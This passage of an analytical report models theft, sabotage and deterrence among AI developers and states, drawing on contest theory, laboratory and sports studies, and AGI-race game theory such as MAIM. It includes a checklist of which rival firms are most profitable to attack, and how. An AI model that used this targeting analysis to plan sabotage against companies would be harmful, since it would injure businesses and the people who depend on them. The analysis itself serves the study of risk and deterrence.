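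Peace in this model also requires the owner to move first. If both sides choose their spending at the same time, each spends tV/(1 + t)². With t at 0.2, that is $1.4 billion each, and the owner nets $6.9 billion instead of $8 billion. There is then no peaceful equilibrium, because an owner who expected no attack would spend nothing on defence, and the other side would attack the undefended asset. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009) reports that Kolmar (2008) likewise found that players can deter theft completely when they invest in defence before the thief invests in taking. An AI developer that hides how well it protects itself may therefore lose some of the deterrent effect, although secrecy can also make an attack harder to plan.

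Defence also has to keep up with attack. *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes* (Grossman, 2004) includes the obsolescence of fortifications among the factors that decide whether a dispute ends peacefully. Suppose an owner has spent the $2 billion that stops an attack when t is 0.2, and better hacking tools then raise t to 0.5. If the owner spends nothing more, the rival will spend $2.3 billion and take 37% of the asset.

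### Adding an expected penalty

So far the attacker has paid only for the attack itself. Suppose that it also faces an expected penalty K, the chance of being caught multiplied by what that would cost it in fines, lost staff, lost customers or retaliation. K does not depend on how much it spends. The attacker's best profit before the penalty is

(√V − √(h/t))²

The rival stays away if this is no more than K, so the defence needed is

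h = t(√V − √K)²

For K below V, this is less than tV. If V is $10 billion, t is 1 and the attacker faces a 25% chance of losing $10 billion, then K is $2.5 billion and the defence needed also costs $2.5 billion. Without a penalty, the owner spent the same amount on defence but lost half the asset, so it netted $2.5 billion. With the penalty, that defence deters the attack, so the owner nets $7.5 billion and nobody pays the penalty.

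The table shows other penalties with t still at 1, in billions of dollars.

| Expected penalty | Defence | Does the rival attack? | Owner nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | Yes | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | No | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.7 | No | 5.3 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | No | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0 | No | 10 |

An expected penalty of about $180 million is enough to turn conflict into peace. But at that level the owner has to spend three quarters of the asset's value on defence and is no better off than before. A larger penalty mainly reduces the defence spending needed to keep the peace. The number of attacks is therefore a poor measure of whether the law works, because a weak law can leave few attacks but very large security budgets.

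Someone has to enforce the penalty. Boyce and Bruner find that when players decide simultaneously how much to spend on production, on conflict and on a shared system of property protection, none of them contributes to the shared system. An outside ruler can end the conflict but may keep the gains. Players can also commit money to protection before they decide how much to fight, but the temptation to let others pay grows with the number of players. In Boyce and Bruner's example, the California gold rush, miners in 1848 helped keep intruders off each other's claims, but the system collapsed after tens of thousands more people arrived. The small number of frontier AI developers should make shared enforcement easier, if they can agree on what counts as theft.

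### Copied knowledge and destroyed value

In these examples the attacker gains exactly what the owner loses. That may be true when a customer switches companies, but it is often untrue when a rival copies knowledge or sabotage destroys something.

Let v be what the attacker would gain, and L what the owner would lose, if the attack succeeded completely. Without a penalty, the defence needed to stop the attack is now tv, since the attacker cares only about its own gain. The owner prefers to stop the attack if t is no more than L/(2v), and otherwise spends L²/(4tv) on defence. When L equals v, these results are the same as the earlier ones. Knowledge usually leaks completely or not at all, so tg/(h + tg) is better read here as the chance that the theft succeeds.

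Suppose a training method is worth $10 billion to its owner and the same to a thief. The owner could keep using the method after a theft but would lose a lead worth $4 billion. If t is 1, the owner spends $400 million on defence, the thief spends $1.6 billion, and the theft succeeds 80% of the time. The owner still nets $6.4 billion on average. Keeping the thief out would cost the owner $10 billion, which is not worth spending to protect a $4 billion lead. It can therefore be rational for a company to protect a valuable secret poorly, even if others would like the secret kept.

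Copying can also reduce the total value of the knowledge. If the thief used the method to start a price war, the owner might lose $8 billion and the thief gain only $3 billion. With t at 1, the owner spends $3 billion on defence, nobody steals the method, and the owner nets $7 billion. If there are several rivals, more than one can steal the same secret.

Destruction is usually easier to deter than theft. Suppose that an attack would destroy a rival's $10 billion business and that the attacker would gain 30 cents for every dollar destroyed. With t at 1, the rival could deter this attack by spending $3 billion on defence, but it would need to spend $10 billion if the attacker could take the whole business. Deterring the destructive attack pays as long as t is no higher than 1.67.

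The damage is much worse above that level. If t is 4, the owner spends $2.1 billion on defence, and the attacker gains $1.75 billion by destroying $5.8 billion of the business. The two companies together lose $6.9 billion, including what they spend on attack and defence. If the attacker could take the business instead of destroying it, they would lose only the $1.7 billion they would spend on attack and defence.

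### Whether better attack technology always makes things worse

Intuitively, better weapons make a conflict worse, and much of the literature on war agrees. When attack has the advantage, wars are more likely, and each state has more reason to fear its neighbour's army and strike first.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that this is true only up to a point. They define the offence-defence balance as everything, apart from the amount of arms, that helps an attacker against a defender, including technology, geography and tactics. In their model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a strong advantage, because small armies are then enough to keep the peace. As attack becomes more effective, they need more arms to keep the peace. Past a certain point they go to war, but further improvements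 in attack then make them better off.

They argue that when attack has a large advantage, states arm less because being the attacker matters more than having a slightly bigger army. Wars are also shorter because they are less likely to end in stalemate. The worst case is therefore an intermediate advantage, where keeping the peace takes large armies and any war is long.

The calculation with the $10 billion asset partly supports them. Total spending on attack and defence is $2 billion when t is 0.2 and peaks at $5.6 billion when t is 2/3. It then falls to $3.1 billion when t is 2 and $1.4 billion when t is 5. So better attack technology doesn't always make things worse, because it can reduce the waste.

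But the owner is worse off with every increase in t. It nets $8 billion when t is 0.2 and $500 million when t is 5. If the asset cost $3 billion to develop, an owner who expected t to be 1 would not develop it, because it would net only $2.5 billion. The finding that waste falls at high values of t therefore assumes that developers still build valuable assets.

The improvement also disappears when attackers destroy value. In the example where the attacker gains 30 cents per dollar destroyed, the two companies' combined loss rises with t and levels off at about $7 billion, because by then most of the business is gone.

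In Bressler and colleagues' model, the winner eliminates the loser and no longer needs an army. But a developer that steals a rival's AI model leaves the rival in business, and both have to spend on defence again when the next AI model appears. Bressler and colleagues also advise caution, because leaders have often overestimated how easily an attack would succeed. One of their examples is the Austro-Hungarian invasion of Serbia in 1914, which its planners expected to be quick. They think states do better to unite by agreement than by war. For AI developers the equivalent would be a merger, though this could leave customers with less choice.

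### When defence attracts attack

More defence can lead to more spending on attack, even in the simple model. With V at $10 billion, t at 1 and no penalty, the attacker spends $2.2 billion against a defence of $1 billion and $2.5 billion against a defence of $2.5 billion. Its spending then falls to $2.1 billion against $5 billion and nothing against $10 billion. The attacker at first spends more to overcome the better defence, until the extra spending is no longer worth the money. The owner's losses fall throughout, from 68% of the asset to 50%, 29% and nothing. A rise in attempted attacks after a developer improves its security is therefore not evidence that the money was wasted.

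Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gives another reason why defence may attract attack. In Bono's model of cybersecurity, an attacker that invests in AI strengthens its attacks and also makes the defender's AI less effective, for instance by learning to evade a detection system. The second effect is larger when there is more defence to undermine, so the attacker's AI spending can at first rise as defence increases, before it falls.

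If the attacker's AI wears down the defence slowly, the attacker stops investing in AI once the defence is moderately strong, although ordinary attacks continue. If it wears down the defence quickly, both sides keep spending heavily. Bono also suggests that defensive AI may have helped start the present arms race by giving attackers a reason to pay for AI tools when these were expensive. Bono has no data to test this interpretation of the model, and thinks the effect has passed because the tools now cost almost nothing to adopt.

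The way a defender organises its security also affects the balance. Suppose it divides its attention among ten systems. If a warning from one system does not help protect the others, then before either side has invested in AI, the attacker's relative advantage from a first investment is ten times what it would be with one system. The advantage is only 1.8 times as large if warnings are half as useful elsewhere as where they arise, and no larger if they are equally useful everywhere. So t depends on more than technology, and a developer may be able to lower it without a larger budget.

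Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, find conditions under which defence stops attacks altogether. In a Stackelberg model, one player moves first and the other responds. Here the defender decides how much to spend on finding flaws in its AI system and on repairing them after a break-in. The attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. If the attacker finds one before the defender does, it profits until the defender repairs the flaw.

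The attacker gives up when the defender's rate of finding flaws, multiplied by its rate of repairing them, reaches a threshold. This threshold rises with the attacker's potential profit and skill at searching, and falls as searching costs more. If the defender repairs flaws twice as fast, it needs to find them only half as fast, because a break-in that lasts half as long is worth half as much to the attacker.

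For a given speed of repair, the defender prefers to stop the attack under the same condition as in the simple model, t ≤ L/(2v). In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, the defender loses twice what the attacker gains from a break-in. Without extra investment, the attacker succeeds half the time. If one more unit of discovery costs no more than 1, the defender buys enough to stop the attack. If it costs 1.5 and a unit of repair costs 2, the defender invests in both but still suffers a break-in one time in three. If a unit of discovery costs at least 2 and a unit of repair at least 6, the defender makes no extra investment. Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers to illustrate the model, so they are not evidence of how often real developers are in each position.

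Much of the difference between the two models comes from their attackers. Majumdar and Chavan's attacker can only search for flaws or do nothing, so a defender who spends enough can always deter it. Bono's attacker can fall back on ordinary methods. Bono adds that a government pursuing a very valuable target will probably respond to better security by switching to simpler attacks, while other attackers may target another company.

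Fixing a flaw quickly helps only against attacks whose profit depends on continued access, such as the use of a hijacked account. A thief who has copied a model file keeps it after the owner fixes the flaw, so an owner worried about that kind of theft has to find the flaw before the thief does.

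## Which rival is attacked, and by whom

The attackers in the previous section had only one possible victim. A developer with several rivals has to choose which one to attack, and part of the benefit goes to competitors that did not contribute to the attack.

### Why attacks pay less in a larger field

In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, Konrad (2000) studied lobbyists who can either promote their own cause or damage a particular competitor's. Konrad concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, meaning it is more likely when there are few competitors, because the saboteur puts in all the effort while the victim's other competitors also benefit.

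The table below uses Tullock's formula to show how quickly the incentive shrinks. All developers start out equal, r is 1 and the prize is worth $10 billion. One developer makes either its own spending 10% more effective or one rival's spending 10% less effective. The table gives the resulting gain in that developer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Developers | Gain from improving by 10% | Gain from cutting one rival by 10% | Value of the cut to the attacker |
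|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | $263m |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.1 | $115m |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | $41m |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | $16m |

With two developers, the attack works slightly better than the improvement, because cutting a rival's effectiveness by 10% has the same effect as raising one's own by 11%. With five, the improvement helps against all four rivals, while the attack weakens only one and also gives each of the three bystanders 0.4 points. An attack that cost $100 million would therefore be profitable with two or three developers but not with five. Together, the four developers that benefit would gain $163 million, more than the attack costs, but each would rather let another pay for it.

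If developers are unequal, their sizes matter more than their number. Let pᵢ be the attacker's chance of winning and pⱼ the target's. When r is 1, cutting the target's effective effort by a small percentage d raises the attacker's chance by about

d · pᵢ · pⱼ

and improving the attacker's own effort by the same percentage raises it by about

d · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

The attack is therefore worth pⱼ/(1 − pᵢ) times as much as the improvement. A higher r multiplies both gains equally, so the ratio stays the same. If eight developers, the number the OECD counts at the frontier, were equally likely to win, the ratio would be about 14%. If two of the eight each had a 45% chance of winning, the ratio between those two would be 82%, and the other six would hardly matter.

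These results apply to attacks on a single rival. If one act made all four rivals 10% less effective, the attacker's chance of winning would rise by 1.7 percentage points, slightly more than if it improved its own effectiveness by 10%, and no other rival would benefit. A developer might achieve this by buying up chips that all its rivals need, or by getting a government to impose rules that cost everyone else more. Having many competitors therefore protects better against a break-in at one company than against attempts to deny all rivals supplies or raise their costs.

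In 2015, Chowdhury and Gurtler found little evidence on whether larger fields see less sabotage, so Konrad's prediction rested on theory. In the one experiment they cite, by Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008), the number of contestants made no difference. But sabotage in that experiment reduced the output of all opponents at once, which removes the free-riding problem.

### Why the strongest rival attracts attacks

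Suppose A has a 50% chance of winning, B has 30% and C has 20%. If C can cut either rival's effective effort by 10%, it gains 1.1 percentage points by attacking A and 0.6 by attacking B. If the attack instead removes a fixed amount of effort, C gains the same from either target when r is 1, but more from attacking A when r is above 1.

*Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) gives a more general reason to attack the strongest rival. In its model, three or more colleagues who know each other's abilities compete for one promotion, which goes to whoever has the highest output. Sabotaging one colleague helps the attacker only if the attacker also beats all the others. Suppose C would beat B 80% of the time but A only 40% of the time. If sabotage turns C's narrow loss to A into a narrow win, C still has to beat B to be promoted, which happens 80% of the time. Sabotaging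 B to the same effect wins C the promotion only 40% of the time, because C must then beat A. Münster shows that, under common assumptions about luck, everyone's best target is the rival with the highest expected output.

These attacks even out the field. In Münster's simplest case, each unit of sabotage destroys the same amount of output, and attackers can switch targets freely. If every contestant finds all their rivals worth attacking, they all have the same chance of winning, because attackers would shift their efforts to whoever was ahead until the advantage disappeared. In one example, a contestant whose costs are up to two and a half times those of two competitors can still win a third of the time.

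The most able contestant can therefore be at a disadvantage. It works harder and loses more of its output to sabotage, but wins no more often than the others. For a wide range of cost functions, its expected payoff is lower than theirs, so it may stay out and leave the contest to the least able.

Kong-Pin Chen's *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (2003) also found that stronger contestants do not necessarily have the best chances of promotion, partly because some people are relatively better at sabotage than at productive work. But as Münster points out, the main target in Chen's model isn't always the contestant with the highest expected output. Each further attack on the same victim does less damage, so it is less worthwhile for everyone to attack the same person.

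Fear of sabotage may discourage investment in a promising newcomer or make a leader hide how far ahead it is, but it is unlikely to drive out an AI developer that has already bought its chips. Chowdhury and Gurtler describe models by Gürtler and Münster in which contestants hold back in early rounds to avoid becoming targets later. In a laboratory test with groups of three, those who led at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage, and participants who expected this made less effort early on. The effect disappears if the leader is so far ahead that the others cannot catch up.

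Münster also finds that "easy victims", whose output is easier to destroy, suffer more sabotage and win less often than others who behave in the same way. In the example with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, suppose that C's attack would make A 10% less effective but the poorly protected B 20% less effective. Attacking B would then raise C's chance by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for attacking A. The second-strongest developer may therefore be the most likely victim if its security is bad.

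The attacker must also decide which part of the rival to attack. Gürtler (2008), cited by Chowdhury and Gürtler, models competing teams and finds that an attacker can do best by attacking only the other team's weakest member. The team depends on all its members, so a further loss is especially damaging when it falls on the one who already contributes least. By analogy, a developer with excellent researchers but too few chips may be most vulnerable to an attack on its chip supply.

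### When the strongest is the attacker

Since the gain from an attack is roughly d · pᵢ · pⱼ, A gains about as much from weakening B as B gains from weakening A. If A, B and C have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, A and B can each gain about 1.6 percentage points from a 10% cut to the other, while C can gain at most 1.1 from a 10% cut to either rival. The two leaders therefore have the most to gain from fighting each other, and C benefits from the damage to both.

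B has a slightly stronger reason than A to attack instead of improving. Attacking A is worth 71% as much to B as improving by the same percentage, compared with 60% for A attacking B. Deutscher and colleagues (2013), as summarised by Chowdhury and Gurtler, similarly find that the weaker player in a two-player contest turns more to sabotage because it gets less out of productive effort.

But sabotaging a leader also makes the race closer, and rivals spend more in a close race. In a model by Kräkel (2005), contestants who foresee this may refrain from sabotage or even help their opponent.

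Amegashie and Runkel (2005), in *Sabotaging Potential Rivals*, describe a contest in which only the strongest player uses sabotage. Four players compete in two semi-finals and a final. In each match the player who spends more wins, but both lose what they spent. Before the semi-finals, each player can also spend to strengthen the weaker player in the other match. Amegashie and Runkel call this indirect sabotage because it is meant to eliminate the stronger player in that match.

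Suppose winning is worth $10 billion to A, $6 billion to B, $4 billion to C and $2 billion to D, and A meets C in one semifinal while B meets D in the other. In the final, the stronger player expects to keep the difference between the two values, and the weaker player expects to keep nothing. A would expect to keep $8 billion against D but only $4 billion against B.

In the model with these numbers, A spends about $420 million on helping D, who then beats B three times out of four. A's expected payoff rises from $4 billion to about $5.1 billion. It would rise further if C did not also fight harder for the chance to meet D. Nobody else pays for sabotage. B, for instance, could help C against A, but B will probably lose to D and never reach the final. With a different pairing in the semi-finals, the only equilibrium has no sabotage.

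The result does not contradict Münster's, because players in this model cannot attack their current opponent. AI developers do not compete in knockout rounds, but the result is still a reason to watch whom a leader helps. A leader could invest in a small company that competes with its closest rival, or sell that company computing power below cost. If this is profitable only because it weakens the rival, it is disruption, although outsiders may see it as generosity towards a start-up.

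### Laboratory contests and the effect of being identified

Because sabotage is usually secret, economists have mostly studied it in the laboratory. In *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests*, Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2004) had 90 students in Bonn compete in fixed groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, participants first decided whether to pay 5 points per attack to raise the costs of one or both opponents. Everyone then chose how much effort to buy, and a wheel of fortune picked the winner, with each participant's chance of winning equal to their share of the group's total effort (Tullock's formula with r = 1). The winner received 1,500 points and the others 500 each. Some groups mixed strong participants with weak ones, for whom the same effort cost 40% more.

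Participants learned how many attacks each person had suffered but not who was responsible. Another 90 students played the same game with the attackers identified. The table shows how often participants attacked when they had the opportunity.

| Group | Attack | Attackers anonymous | Attackers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equals | On each other | 48% | 54% |
| Two strong, one weak | Strong on strong | 61% | 42% |
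| | Strong on weak | 55% | 36% |
| | Weak on strong | 50% | 43% |
| One strong, two weak | Weak on strong | 74% | 56% |
| | Weak on weak | 67% | 42% |
| | Strong on weak | 50% | 61% |

Participants who cared only about money would have attacked at every opportunity, so people held back a good deal. In the anonymous version, opponents took 74% of their chances to attack a lone strong participant and 58% of their chances to attack the weak ones. This fits the idea that the strongest is the main target, but weak participants did not attack the strong one significantly more than they attacked each other. In groups with two strong participants, the strong ones attacked each other slightly more than they attacked the weak one, a barely significant difference. There were only ten groups of each type, so small differences mean little.

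The evidence is clearer that weak participants attacked a strong opponent less when they faced two strong opponents rather than one. Harbring and colleagues interpret this as resignation. It could also be a sensible response, since weakening one strong opponent does little good if the other is likely to win anyway.

Identifying attackers reduced sabotage in the mixed groups but not in groups of equals. The reduction came from the two participants of the same type. The participant of the other type did not attack significantly less, and a lone strong participant attacked more often than before, though this increase could be due to chance.

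When participants knew who had attacked them, they were more likely to attack that person in the next round. When the attacker was anonymous, they still retaliated, but less precisely. In groups with two strong participants, a strong one who had suffered one attack hit both opponents 46% of the time when the attacker was anonymous and 21% when the attacker was known. Some of this retaliation must have hit participants who had not attacked. If developers behaved similarly, an untraceable attack could start a conflict with an uninvolved company.

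Other experiments in the survey by Chowdhury and Gurtler suggest that fear of retaliation deters people from attacking. But in an experiment by Bolle and colleagues (2014), where people could retaliate against retaliation, conflicts could escalate until everyone ended up with the worst possible result.

### Evidence from sport

Sport is useful for studying sabotage because officials record the offences. *Sabotage in Contests: An Overview* (Amegashie, 2013) summarises research by Balafoutas and colleagues on 1,422 fights at judo world championships. They counted penalised acts that hinder an opponent's attack as sabotage. Lower-ranked fighters committed more of these acts, and higher-ranked fighters suffered more of them. From 2009 a fighter could commit one such act without a penalty, and the number of acts rose considerably. Other things may have changed between the 2007 and 2009 championships,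 but one would expect more sabotage when the penalty for it is reduced.

Brown and Chowdhury studied 9,646 British horse races from 2010, a year with 2,564 alleged cases of interference and 847 guilty verdicts. Interference was much more likely in handicap races, where better horses carry extra weight to make the race more even. This suggests that close competition encourages sabotage. A study of Spanish football similarly found that fewer players were sent off when one team had a large lead.

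The judo and horse racing results are compatible, although they seem to conflict on whether a gap in ability encourages sabotage. The judo study shows who attacks whom in an unequal match, while the racing study shows that attacks are more common when the field is more equal. Both could apply to AI, where a second-placed developer might attack the leader if it is close behind but not if it is far behind.

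### How the prizes affect the choice of target

A larger gap between the rewards for winning and losing makes both production and sabotage more attractive. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that after Spain's football league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams fielded more attackers and defenders and committed more fouls. They count the extra defenders as sabotage, but this report would class most of what defenders do as defence, so the fouls are better evidence of sabotage. Several laboratory experiments also found more sabotage when the prize gap was larger.

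Rank alone can motivate sabotage. Chowdhury and Gurtler describe an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which participants received a fixed wage, yet some paid to damage other people's results when they could see how they ranked. A developer might likewise attack a rival to stay at the top of a public ranking, though a high ranking usually brings in customers as well.

The gap between second and third prize also affects which rival is attacked. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) studies three contestants who compete for first, second and third place. If only first place pays, the best target is the stronger opponent. If first and second pay the same and third pays less, the best target is the weaker opponent, because the attacker only has to avoid coming last. Between these extremes, the best target depends on the size of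 the prizes and on how luck affects the ranking.

Suppose three developers need new funding and investors will support only two. The second-ranked developer can protect itself most easily by weakening the third. If customers are about to choose a single supplier, it should attack the leader instead.

### From students and athletes to firms

The rate of attacks in these studies is a poor guide to how often firms would attack their rivals. In the experiment by Harbring and colleagues, attackers gave up 5 points per attack, winners received an extra 1,000, and retaliation was the only punishment. The instructions also never used the word "sabotage". Amegashie describes a later experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch in which sabotage was less common when the instructions used the word and presented the task as a job. A company's staff would know they were committing sabotage and could go to prison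 for it.

Athletes are experienced competitors with a lot at stake, but a referee sees most fouls and punishes them immediately. An attack on an AI company may stay hidden for months, and a court may take years to punish it. A judo match also has only two contestants, so judo can't be used to test whether free-riding reduces sabotage in larger groups.

Firms sometimes try to damage a competitor. In the 1890s, according to Chowdhury and Gurtler, John H. Patterson of the National Cash Register Company employed men to follow rival salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders. But this is an anecdote, and in 2015 Chowdhury and Gurtler found hardly any field studies of sabotage outside sport. An early exception was a survey of Australian employees, who helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance.

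Among firms, these effects are more likely to keep their direction than their size. Firms have at least as much reason as students to attack more when it is cheap and the prize is large. They also have lawyers and managers who can work out whether a rival would benefit from an attack. Firms are less likely to retaliate indiscriminately because they can investigate first, whereas the students had to decide in the next round. AI developers also deal repeatedly and often trade with each other, which gives them reasons for restraint that most of these studies leave out.

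### A checklist for a given rivalry

1. **Number of serious rivals.** Estimate each developer's chance of winning the particular customers or resource at stake, and calculate pⱼ/(1 − pᵢ) for each possible attacker and target. At 0.8, an attack is nearly as useful as an equal improvement. At 0.2, it has to be at least five times as cheap to be the better choice. Do not use this ratio for an act that would weaken all rivals at once.
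2. **Gap to the leader.** If the leader is within reach, look first at the two strongest developers, and then at any strong developer with poor security. If nobody can catch the leader, attacks on it are pointless, but there may still be a fight for second place. Check too whether the leader is helping a competitor of its closest rival.
3. **Traceability.** Ask whether the victim could identify the attacker, and how soon. A traceable attack carries a higher expected penalty, but in the Bonn experiment identification did not reduce sabotage among equals. If the victim could only guess, consider which innocent company it would suspect.
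4. **Prize spread.** Compare what first, second and last place are worth. A large gap between first and second makes the leader the natural target, while a large gap between the last two places puts the weakest developer at risk. If all the places are worth about the same, even a cheap attack may not pay.

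## When a decisive prize makes attack worth the penalty

A developer that falls behind with one model can usually try again with the next. Some researchers expect these second chances to end once somebody builds AGI, because the winner could use it to improve its own AI too quickly for anyone else to catch up. A company that believes this, rightly or wrongly, has a much stronger reason to attack a rival, because the possible gain from an attack grows with the size of the prize, while fines and legal damages mostly stay the same.

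### The pre-emption calculation

An attack pays if

Δp · V > C + K + R

Here Δp is the increase in the attacker's chance of winning, V is the difference in value between winning and losing, and C is the cost of the attack. K is the expected penalty from courts, customers and staff, and R is the expected loss from the victim's retaliation.

Suppose an attack costs a company $1 billion and raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and the victim cannot retaliate. The company has a 30% chance of being caught, which would cost it $20 billion, so the expected penalty K is $6 billion. If the prize is worth $100 billion, the attack brings in $5 billion on average but costs $7 billion, so the company refrains. If the prize is worth $2 trillion, the attack brings in $100 billion on average for the same $7 billion, so the company attacks. The attack breaks even when the prize is worth $140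 billion.

An attack can pay even if the company thinks the larger prize is unlikely. If it sees a 3% chance of a $2 trillion prize and otherwise expects $100 billion, V averages $157 billion and the attack pays. At 2%, V averages $138 billion and the attack doesn't pay. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within one percentage point, so the formula is unreliable in cases like this.

Even when the prize is very large, retaliation can still deter an attack if it reduces the attacker's chance of winning. If the victim recovers 4.8 of the 5 percentage points the attacker gained, the remaining gain is worth only $4 billion, even with $2 trillion at stake. But the victim has to retaliate before the contest ends. If the prize settles everything, there are also no later rounds in which the victim could take revenge or refuse to do business.

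Anthropic's stock market value of about $2 trillion includes the profits the company would make in second place, so it is not an estimate of V.

### Sabotage as a deterrent between states

Most work on decisive prizes is about states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the best-known idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and compares it to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because they expect devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying data centres.

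An invented example shows the logic. A leading state decides whether to race, and a follower then decides whether to sabotage it.

| | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Leader races, follower does nothing | 100 | −100 |
| Leader races, follower sabotages | −20 | −20 |

If the leader races, the follower prefers sabotage, because losing 20 is better than losing 100. The leader can foresee this, so it holds back and no attack takes place. Deterrence works only if the follower can see the race in time and would carry out the attack.

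Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the follower. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, and Delaney puts the chance that China expects this at about 70%. The second is that China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60%). The third is that, if so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States carries on anyway.

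Deterrence may fail because the follower might not notice in time that the leader is racing. In the example, the leader gains by racing if the chance of timely detection is below 83%. Delaney thinks progress will probably be gradual enough to notice, but a sudden breakthrough could surprise China, where doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people. It is also unclear when a project becomes intolerable, so the leader could expand in small steps. Delaney replies that an unclear limit can still deter, as one deters Russia from sending more aircraft into NATO airspace.

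In the earlier calculations, stronger defence kept the peace by making attacks unprofitable, but under MAIM it can remove the threat of sabotage that holds the leader back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that this threat keeps the peace only while states can see each other's projects and damage them. They probably can today, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that may change. MAIM would therefore need security that keeps out terrorists and criminals but is weak enough for rival states to get through. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that supporters of MAIM might want.

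Sabotage could also escalate. If it could start a war in which the follower would lose more than 100, the follower would rather lose the race, and the leader has no reason to fear sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the basic threat of sabotage is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Delaney is less sure, since chips are concentrated in a few places and a state could start with cyberattacks and cable cutting, leaving time to negotiate. However, the leader could withstand a milder attack more easily, and could move its work into underground data centres or spread it over many sites.

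### Models in which holding back fails

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less optimistic than Hendrycks and colleagues about the threat of sabotage. The paper, published by the American research organisation RAND, begins by modelling a single encounter between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so both sabotage.

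Root then adds repeated encounters, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated encounters is surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation by giving players future benefits to lose. One possible explanation is that a state weakened in one round starts the next at a disadvantage. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last version, which adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals.

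David Tan's model in *The Suicide Region* is about pre-emption by speed. Two states decide when to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one does. The leader pays an investment I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the leader gets a share 1 − S of its value V while the follower gets S. Otherwise both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

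Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better than following once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But the leader expects a profit only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Suppose I is $100 billion, π is 80%, D is $1 trillion and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. A state would rather lead than follow once AGI is worth $125 billion, but it expects a loss unless AGI is worth $375 billion. Between those values it deploys at an expected loss, which is the "suicide region" of the title. Doubling D raises the upper limit to $625 billion but leaves the lower one at $125 billion, so a small disaster that frightens everyone doesn't slow the race in this model. Sharing the prize does slow it, and if S is one half, neither state has a reason to go first.

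A state has more reason to rush if it thinks its rival is less careful. If it thinks its own AGI would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 70%, leading is worth an extra $100 billion to it (the 10-point difference multiplied by D). That covers the whole investment, so the state would deploy AGI even if the product earned nothing.

The players in Tan's model can only deploy or wait. If they could also attack, D would affect their choices again. A follower in the first example expects to lose $200 billion from its rival's deployment, so it would pay up to that much for an attack that prevented deployment altogether. A shared danger can therefore be a strong motive for sabotage even when it does nothing to slow a race.

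### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The usual argument for racing is that a developer should build whatever its rivals do. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that this is true only for some payoffs. In their model, two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. A careful country facing an accelerating one comes first with probability x, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

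(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, accelerating against a careful rival is worth 16. When c is 10, both developers accelerate. When c is 20, both being careful is also an equilibrium, and whether they reach it depends on whether they trust each other to be careful.

In this version of the model, the countries also earn money while they wait for AGI. With c at 10 and a fixed strategy for each country, caution is stable if it earns enough extra in each round. The extra needed is 0.67 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving per round, and 6 if the chance is 50%. Ordinary business therefore restrains the countries less when they think AGI is close.

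*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes a more direct case for restraint. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one builds it, there is a chance q of a catastrophe that costs each side D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. Building alone then brings

(1 − q)W − qD

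This is less than 0, the payoff from mutual restraint, once q exceeds W/(W + D). The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but may settle for a rabbit if they don't trust each other. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both sides prefer mutual restraint.

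The table gives one side's payoffs in trillions of dollars, with W at $1 trillion and D at $9 trillion.

| Chance of catastrophe | Neither builds | Only this side builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 |
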